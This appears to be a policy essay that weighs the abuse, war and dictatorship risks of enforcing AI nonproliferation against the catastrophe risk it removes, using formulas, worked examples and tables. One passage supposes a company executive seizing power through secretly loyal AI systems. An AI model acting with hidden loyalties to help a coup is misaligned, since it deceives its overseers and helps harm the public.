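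The first step has already happened if one of the enforcers is a dictatorship, and China would be one of the two leaders of MIRI's proposed halt. Setting the first row to 100% raises the middle result from 0.03% to 1%. That would be lock-in within one country, though. The Chinese government also already has extensive surveillance powers, so enforcement would probably add less to its control than the middle figure for the second step implies.

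### Dictatorship without enforcement

Refusing to enforce nonproliferation still leaves some risk of dictatorship, because a terrible attack could lead frightened voters to accept a crackdown far harsher than any chip register. The Nazi government used the Reichstag fire of February 1933 to suspend civil liberties the next day, and they stayed suspended until 1945. Crackdowns usually end less badly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, Congress expanded surveillance within seven weeks, but the United States remained a democracy.

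If AI spreads unchecked, a private actor could also seize power, such as a company executive with secretly loyal AI systems or a rebel group that can suddenly afford an automated army. Enforcement would reduce the number of people who could try, but it could make the remaining developers more dangerous by removing their competitors.

As with the risk of war, only the difference enforcement makes to the total risk should count against it. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty AI attack within ten years is 10% without enforcement and 6% with it, and that 2% of such attacks lead to a lasting dictatorship.

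| Route to lasting dictatorship within ten years | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Crackdown after an attack | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Private actor seizes power | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Enforcer abuses its powers | 0% | 0.10% |
| Total | 0.30% | 0.27% |

In this example, enforcement slightly reduces the risk of dictatorship, even though the enforcer has a real chance of becoming the dictator. But the example assumes that a crackdown is equally dangerous with or without enforcement. A government that already had a register of every chip, a way to switch them off and inspectors in every laboratory could crack down more thoroughly. If this doubled the chance that an attack led to lasting dictatorship, from 2% to 4%, the risk from crackdowns with enforcement would rise to 0.24% and the total risk to 0.39%. Enforcement would then increase the overall risk of dictatorship, even though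 it prevented four in ten attacks.

How useful enforcement powers would be in a later crackdown matters as much as how often the enforcer abuses them. A secret police force could do little with location checks or limits on very large training runs, but a great deal with individual off switches and powers to search homes.

### Whether repression creates attackers

Enforcement could also increase the number of people who want to cause destruction. Someone whose home the police have searched, or whose research has become a crime, may come to hate the government enough to attack it. Since dangerous technology lets a few people do great harm, even a small increase could matter.

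In the earlier biological example, with ten groups trying, perfect enforcement cut the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the repression needed for this doubled the number of groups to twenty, the risk would return to 0.2%, and people would have lost their freedom with no reduction in risk.

LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) tested whether harsh measures backfire by studying six British strategies against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. They found more support for a backlash than for deterrence. Only one strategy, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a significant fall in the risk of new attacks. The result supports the argument that measures like soldiers in the streets and detention without trial backfire, but it is weak evidence about asking cloud companies to check their customers.

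Terrorism also does not simply rise with repression. In *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (2006), the economist Alberto Abadie found that the risk of terrorism was highest in countries with an intermediate level of political freedom. The risk was lower in very repressive states, perhaps because people there find it hard to organise. A backlash may therefore not keep growing as enforcement becomes harsher, though this does not justify severe repression. Some of the attackers would also exist without enforcement, because unrestricted AI can make people angry too, for instance by taking their jobs.

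### How safeguards have performed

Courts can stop an abuse only if someone sues in time and there is an official act to challenge. In June 2026 the legal website Just Security argued that courts would immediately block any compulsory licensing that lacked a basis in law. But the Commerce Department's order lasted 18 days, which is shorter than most lawsuits. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so it had no order to challenge.

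Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation on 9 March, and a judge temporarily blocked it that month, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law, partly because the country was at war. Lin's final ruling came exactly six months after Hegseth's announcement. A week later, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The courts have limited the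 damage, but slowly, and Anthropic could afford the lawyers it needed to pursue the case.

Expiry dates force legislators to decide whether to renew a power, but they may still renew it. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadline had some effect, since the last renewal added restrictions on the FBI and ran for only two years. A proposal to require warrants for searches about Americans failed on a tied vote in the House. Several surveillance powers that Congress created after the 2001 attacks were originally due to expire in 2005 but lasted until 2020. An expiry date gives no protection once the enforcer controls the vote. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit, and the regime extended it.

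The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a stronger version, in which emergency powers need a larger majority each time they come up for renewal, rising to 80%. A minority could then end the emergency without first winning an election. But the danger from AI may not shrink as the required majority grows, so a minority could also end controls that were still necessary.

Divided authority failed in the Pentagon case because the officials who shared it with Hegseth worked for him. The law at issue in Lin's court requires the secretary to consult other officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Hegseth announced the designation on social media four days before the formal decision, and the officials recommended it only after his announcement. Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures they had considered.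 Multi-party control of chips is meant to avoid this weakness by requiring consent from people whom no single government can dismiss.

Public reporting has a better record, although it usually comes late. The surveillance court's findings about the FBI became public 13 months after the ruling, and together with yearly statistics they gave Congress evidence it could act on. The government's framework for reviewing AI models provides no comparable information. It was reportedly complete in early August 2026, and by September the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing for details (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Center for American Progress accepts that presidents may temporarily need the power to restrict models, but it wants Congress to pair any such power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional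 override.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that good intentions at the start offer much protection, because a later administration will inherit the power and use it politically. Writing rules into law would help, but a judge or legislator also has to be able to check the facts. If only the government can test a model, nobody else can tell whether it is as dangerous as the government claims. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend sharing powerful AI capabilities among several independent institutions, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and setting rules that stop these systems from assisting a coup, whoever gives the order.

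## Putting harms and benefits in one calculation

An estimate of how much enforcement powers will be abused is useful only when compared with the danger that enforcement removes. Analysts who recommend strong measures against catastrophe often weigh that danger against the measures' financial cost but leave out how people might abuse the new powers.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom estimates the cost of one of the most extreme measures. To guard against a technology that would let almost anyone destroy a city, he imagines requiring everyone to wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI systems watch the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than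 1% of the world's economic output. He thinks it would probably save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

The $140 covers equipment and staff, but not lost privacy or the chance that a government uses the tags against its opponents. World income is roughly $14,000 per person, so if people would give up 5% of their income to avoid wearing the tag, the harm to them would be equivalent to losing $700 a year, five times Bostrom's figure.

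Bostrom acknowledges the omission, writing that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides", partly because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that he thinks they are minor. Later he briefly lists some of them: despots could protect themselves from rebellion, people might stop saying anything unusual, and a world government with a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He doesn't weigh these harms against the benefits or judge the overall balance. He aims to add a neglected reason for surveillance to the debate, and he makes its strength depend on how likely such a technology is. That is a reasonable aim for a paper, but it means that nobody should quote the $140 as if it accounted for the harms of universal surveillance.

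Scher and Thiergart expect that, in most cases, the risks a treaty prevents will outweigh the privacy harms of verifying it, but they estimate neither. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Because this comparison weighs lives against money, it is better suited to setting a research budget than to judging an agency that can switch off chips.

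*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes a regulator that minimises the risk of catastrophe subject to two limits, one on how much service an AI company's customers can lose and one on how long any capability can be delayed. Neither limit covers what a regulator might do with its influence over a company's computers.

### The formula

A single formula can include the harms that these comparisons omit:

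net benefit = (p₀ − p₁)Lc − (q₁ − q₀)La − rLw − K

Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *q* is the chance of lasting abuse, such as a dictatorship that nobody can remove. The subscript 0 means without enforcement and 1 means with it. The added chance of war is *r*. Lc, La and Lw are the losses from a catastrophe, from lasting abuse and from war. K covers the ordinary expenses and harms, which are nearly certain, including inspectors' salaries, delayed medicines, lost privacy, and limited abuses common enough to estimate as a rate. All the probabilities must cover the same period, which is ten years in the example below.

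As in the earlier estimates of war and dictatorship, only the difference enforcement makes counts, and it can be the opposite of what people expect. If coercion prevents more wars than it causes, *r* is negative. Enforcement could even make a catastrophe more likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation would leave the world dependent on a few models, so attackers could exploit one flaw in many applications at once. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Nonproliferation would also leave fewer researchers with the access they need to make models safer.

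Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units, and enforcement lowers its chance from 5% to 3%, a gain of 2 units. The added risk of war subtracts 0.2 units and ordinary costs subtract 0.3, leaving 1.5. If lasting abuse is a loss of 50 units, each percentage point of added abuse risk is an expected loss of half a unit. Enforcement therefore breaks even if it raises the probability of lasting abuse by 3 percentage points.

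| Change to the example | Benefit before counting abuse | Break-even abuse probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 3% |
| Lasting abuse is as bad as the catastrophe (La = 100) | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Enforcement works poorly (p₁ = 4.5%) | 0 | Zero |
| Catastrophe is four times as likely (p₀ = 20%, p₁ = 12%) | 7.5 | 15% |
| Catastrophe is a fifth as likely (p₀ = 1%, p₁ = 0.6%) | −0.1 | None, because enforcement already does net harm |

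The earlier illustrative estimate of lasting capture in a democracy was 0.03%, with a high value of 1%, both below the 3% in the first row. With these numbers, the argument that enforcement won't work is a stronger objection than the argument that it will end in dictatorship. But if enforcement works as poorly as in the third row, even a tiny added chance of abuse makes it a net harm.

The result also depends on how large a catastrophe the 100 units represent. At $10 million per life, an attack that kills a million people is a loss of $10 trillion, so the ordinary costs of 0.3 units come to $30 billion. If the catastrophe kills all 340 million Americans, the same 0.3 units come to about $10 trillion, which is a third of a year's US output and more than any plausible enforcement budget. The financial costs therefore hardly matter when the risk is extinction, and the decision depends mostly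 on how the change in *p* compares with the change in *q*.

The risk of abuse matters far more when the catastrophe being prevented is smaller. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be much worse than an attack that kills a million people. If the dictatorship is ten times as bad, La is 1,000 and the break-even abuse probability falls from 3% to 0.15%. Powers that might be acceptable for preventing extinction can therefore be unacceptable for preventing terrorism, even if they work equally well against both.

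### When to stop

The formula treats ten years as one block. But the benefit of enforcement may shrink as dangerous capabilities get cheaper, while the powers can be abused for as long as they exist. In a second example, enforcement removes 1 unit of expected loss in its first year and half as much in each later year, while abuse adds 0.2 units every year.

| Year | Loss removed that year | Cost of abuse that year | Total net benefit so far |
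|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

The best time to end the policy is after year three. From year four, abuse does more harm each year than enforcement prevents, and by the end of year ten this has cancelled the entire gain from the first three years. The ten-year total alone would therefore make the policy look pointless, even though its first three years were well worthwhile.

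How long enforcement should last depends less on the harm from abuse than on how quickly the benefit declines. Halving the harm from abuse to 0.1 a year extends the best duration by only one year. If the benefit fell by 20% a year instead of 50%, enforcement would be worth keeping for eight years.

The expiry date should therefore be set for when the yearly benefit of enforcement is likely to fall below its yearly harm, which can be well before the danger has passed. In the example, enforcement still prevents some harm in year four. Officials seeking an extension could truthfully say so, and legislators would need to ask whether it still prevents more harm than it causes. Sytsma expects controls to gain only a limited amount of time, which is another reason to set the date in advance.

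The harm also has to end when the law expires. If the files and off switches remain after year three and keep doing 0.1 units of harm a year, the total at year ten is 0.45 instead of 1.15. A good expiry clause would require the enforcer to delete its files and give every chip a permanent licence.

Early expiry suits a control on a capability that is getting cheaper, but it may not suit a limit on frontier training, because the danger from the best models could grow. If enforcement removed 0.1 units in the first year and that amount doubled each year, it would do net harm for two years and then become very valuable. An expiry date after year two would end it just before then. Bostrom doubts that governments would build a system of control in time if they waited for clear danger, because decades of fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament. For frontier limits, requiring regular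 votes on renewal, with independent evidence about the newest models, makes more sense than fixing a final date.

### How bad lock-in would be

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers both extinction and severe, permanent damage to humanity's potential, so a permanent dictatorship could qualify. To compare such a dictatorship with extinction, an analyst has to quantify how bad life under the regime would be and how long the regime would last.

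Suppose a year of life under the regime is worth 60% of a year in a free society. If extinction is a loss of 100, a permanent regime is a loss of 40. If the regime has only a one in four chance of being permanent, and otherwise falls within fifty years, the expected loss is about 10, because fifty years is a tiny part of a future that could last many thousands of years. If life under the regime would be worse than not existing, a permanent regime is a loss of more than 100.

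| Assumptions about the regime | La | Break-even abuse probability |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, with life worth 60% as much | 40 | 3.75% |
| The same, but with a one in four chance of being permanent | 10 | 15% |
| Permanent, with each year as bad as half a free year is good | 150 | 1% |
| Lasts fifty years, counting only people alive today | About 40 | 3.75% |

People who care only about those alive today should worry more about a temporary dictatorship, relative to extinction, than people who also care about future generations. A fifty-year regime would cover most of the years that people alive today have left, so for them it would be nearly as bad as a permanent one. Someone who also counts thousands of later generations can regard those fifty years as a small loss compared with extinction.

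An analyst has to avoid discounting twice for the chance that a regime falls. The earlier estimate of 0.03% already included a 20% chance that nobody could reverse the outcome, so it should be paired with the loss from a truly permanent regime, which in this example is 40 rather than 10.

### Steps that nobody can reverse

An irreversible step prevents people from acting on what they learn later, so waiting can be better even when going ahead looks worthwhile. Suppose publishing a model's weights has a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm and otherwise does 3 units of good. Publishing now is worth 0.7 units on average. If a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay reduced the good to 2.5 units, waiting would be worth 2.25 units on average.

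The same reasoning counts against enforcement that is hard to undo. The US government lifted its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, but an off switch in a chip's circuits would remain after the government that required it had left office. If two measures have about the same expected benefit, the one a later government can remove is better.

Waiting is valuable only if someone uses the time to learn. If the developer in the example waits a year without running tests, it faces the same gamble with 0.5 units less to gain. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice if the danger arrives before the enforcer is ready.

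### Rights and unequal burdens

Adding up gains and losses can justify almost any treatment of a few people if enough others benefit. Bostrom expects that if several great cities had been destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If each plotter would otherwise kill a million people, this policy would prevent more harm than it caused, even if a wrongful imprisonment is as bad as a death. The same would be true with ten thousand innocent prisoners for every plotter.

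Many people think a government may not take such measures even if the benefits outweigh the harms. Kapoor and Narayanan say that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it is unclear how to quantify violations of this principle. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority.

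An analyst can respect rights by excluding some measures before doing the calculation. A legislature might rule out detention without trial and warrantless home searches, then use the formula to compare the remaining options. But people outside the AI companies also have a claim not to be exposed to serious danger without their consent. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can reasonably reject a company's decision to build it. Excluding measures on rights grounds therefore helps most against those that target innocent people, such as mass searches, and less in deciding whether a state may regulate a handful of developers.

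A single total also doesn't show who is harmed and who benefits. Sanctions might deprive a holdout country's poorest citizens of health care while most of the benefit goes to richer countries. Compensation, such as supervised access to medical AI, can make up for some of these losses, but it cannot help people who die in a strike. At a minimum, an analysis should list each affected group's losses before adding them up.

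### When one guess decides the result

Kapoor and Narayanan reject this kind of calculation for AI. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude, because there is no record of similar events, like the one insurers have for car accidents, and no precise model, like the one poker players use to work out their odds. They also think nobody can reliably measure the benefits that people lose when policies restrict access to AI.

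Kapoor and Narayanan add that the true risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI may be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements showed that it would miss. Kapoor and Narayanan think research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind AI takeover scenarios hold. They consider the risk of nuclear war different because it depends on future events that no measurement can reveal today.

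In Gan's results, the estimated value of a policy depends heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts that risk to 51% if it starts at 75%, or to 14% if it starts at 25%. If a catastrophe counts as 100 units, the policy is worth 24 units in the first case, 11 in the second, and none to someone who thinks the risk is zero.

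Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that AI risk can be estimated. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. This would force people to state their assumptions, but the resulting estimates could still be badly wrong. After the September 2001 attacks, many people feared that insurers would stop covering terrorism because its scale was so uncertain, and Brian Jackson notes in a RAND paper that AI involves similar uncertainty.

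A government that rejects enforcement because nobody knows the risk is still acting as if the benefit were smaller than the harm. Calculating with rough numbers can at least show which guess matters most. If enforcement might lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 to 10 percentage points, the benefit in the first example ranges from 0.1 to 10 units. Varying the risk of lasting abuse from zero to 1% changes the result by at most half a unit, so evidence on whether enforcement works would be more useful than a better estimate of the chance of dictatorship. If lasting abuse is instead counted as a loss of 1,000 units, the evidence and the estimate are about equally important.

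The formula uses the average of the possible values, which can be far from the middle estimate when the values vary this much. If the middle estimate of the abuse risk is 0.03% but there is a one in ten chance that the true figure is 1%, the average is about 0.13%, or about four times the middle estimate.

Some people give extinction an almost infinite weight because it would prevent all later generations. The same reasoning gives a permanent dictatorship a similarly huge weight, so it doesn't justify every harsh measure that slightly reduces the risk of extinction. Ordinary costs, such as money, and all but the worst wars do become negligible. In the first example, if lasting abuse is still half as bad as extinction, leaving out those smaller harms would raise the break-even probability of abuse only from 3% to 4%.

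Kapoor and Narayanan would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong, instead of calculating. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders qualifies because it is useful whether or not attackers use AI. But they admit that some choices offer no such policy. Containing a superintelligence might require central control, whereas protecting society from people who misuse AI requires spreading power more widely. A government choosing between these aims has to judge which danger is greater.

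### Risk-risk analysis

In their book *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener compare the risk that a policy is meant to reduce with the new risks it creates. They sort the new risks by whether they are of the same kind and whether they fall on the same people. Applied to AI nonproliferation, their four types look like this:

| Type | Kind of risk | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
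| Offset | Same | Same people | Repression creates new terrorists at home |
| Substitution | Different | Same people | A country suffers fewer attacks but becomes a dictatorship |
| Transfer | Same | Other people | Dangerous training moves to a country with weaker rules |
| Transformation | Different | Other people | Sanctions impoverish the population of a holdout |

The method is good at revealing harms that a budget leaves out, and it would have made the omission in Bostrom's $140 figure obvious. It also leads analysts to look for policies that reduce both kinds of risk at once. Defences against hacking, for example, can make an attack less damaging without giving anyone power over other people's chips.

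A list of risks doesn't show which is largest, so opponents of any policy can keep adding unlikely side effects until doing nothing looks safest. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz criticised the method in 2002 for paying too little attention to side benefits. A fair list for AI would include these benefits, such as a chip register helping the police to find stolen chips.

### Break-even analysis

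Break-even analysis is a way to calculate how much good a policy would have to do to justify its costs. In 2011, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used it to examine the extra money that the United States was spending each year on homeland security. They found that, to be justified, this spending would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square bombing of 2010, or more than four a day. One can doubt that there were that many attacks without knowing the true number.

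In a 2025 report for RAND, Jackson and David Frelinger examined what would have to be true for measures against AI disasters to be worth their cost. According to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a summary on the discussion website Society Speaks, a March 2026 RAND study used this method to examine whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI research could be justified under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

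The method works best when the answer is extreme, as it was for homeland security. A break-even abuse probability of 3% is less helpful, because reasonable people can disagree about whether the true probability is above or below it. The threshold also depends on the other guesses, as the earlier tables show, so quoting it alone can make a decision look more certain than it is. Research spending is an easier case than enforcement because its main cost is money. Applying the method to enforcement requires a separate estimate of how people might abuse the new powers.

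### The test for extraordinary measures

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a test that needs no probabilities. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government measure more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects and not harm that has occurred.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
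- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

No single feature disqualifies a measure, but a measure needs a stronger justification for each one it has. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had all three. A location check required by Congress would have at most two, since it would go through the legislature. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask advocates of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop, because otherwise their demands are likely to grow as AI improves. They fear that governments would gain more power with each new technology that has dangerous uses.

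Some historical evidence supports valuing the normal legislative process. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. An executive order could have taken effect without that change.

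The test sets no standard for how strong the justification has to be, and it doesn't account for the size of the danger. A ban meant to prevent a bad cold and a ban meant to prevent extinction could have the same three features. The test's objection to precaution is also weakest for the gravest dangers, because nobody can wait for extinction to occur before acting. The normal process can also produce very intrusive laws. If a parliament openly voted to monitor every home computer, the measure would have fewer of the three features than an 18-day executive order. The test is useful for deciding which measures need the closest scrutiny, but that scrutiny still requires some estimate of benefits and harms.

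### The four enforcement options

A calculation needs a separate estimate for each enforcement option, because the options differ so much in intrusiveness.

| Option | Whom it covers | What it reveals | What the enforcer can then do | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of devices and data centres | Large operators at first, and eventually households if the target is a fixed capability | Who owns or rents chips, and how much they use | Inspect sites, fine owners, block sales, seize chips | The law is easy to repeal, but the records remain |
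| On-chip governance | Every owner of a chip with the function | Anything from a rough location to details of training | Anything from sending an inspector to switching off one owner's chips | Easy for a software location check, almost impossible for a switch in the circuits |
| International inspection | Data-centre operators, and also researchers if the treaty restricts research | Hardware, code, unpublished ideas and sometimes military secrets | Report violations, stop computations, refer researchers for prosecution | A state can expel inspectors but can't make them forget what they saw |
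| Coercion of holdouts | The whole population of the country, and its neighbours if war follows | Little in itself, though choosing targets requires spying | Cut off trade, sabotage projects, destroy data centres | Trade can resume, but the dead stay dead |

In the formula, monitoring mainly raises K while it covers only companies, but it also raises *q* once it extends to private homes. On-chip governance can add very little to either if it only tracks location, but it could add a lot to *q* if it includes individual off switches. Coercion mainly raises *r*.

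The options also affect one another. An agreement that starts before chip controls are ready has to rely more on inspectors. Scher and Thiergart note that many methods for checking a treaty would work for domestic regulation. Using the same methods for both saves money, but it means a government could use a system built to watch a foreign rival to monitor its own companies.

### Common errors and their direction

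Some mistakes make enforcement look better than it is:

- Counting the whole risk of catastrophe as a benefit, when enforcement removes only part of it.
- Treating a delay as if it prevented the danger permanently.
- Comparing enforcement with doing nothing, when governments could build defences instead.
- Leaving out abuse because it is hard to estimate, which amounts to setting it at zero.
- Comparing ten years of benefits with one year of abuse risk.
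- Assuming that every measure works as designed from the first day.
- Ignoring harm to people in other countries.

Other mistakes make it look worse:

- Blaming enforcement for dictatorships and wars that would have happened anyway.
- Judging today's danger by tests of older AI models.
- Judging a location check by the harm that an off switch could do.
- Counting the same loss of privacy both as an ordinary cost and as part of lasting abuse.
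- Leaving out side benefits, such as less theft of chips.
- Treating a regime that might last a decade as if it were certain to be permanent.
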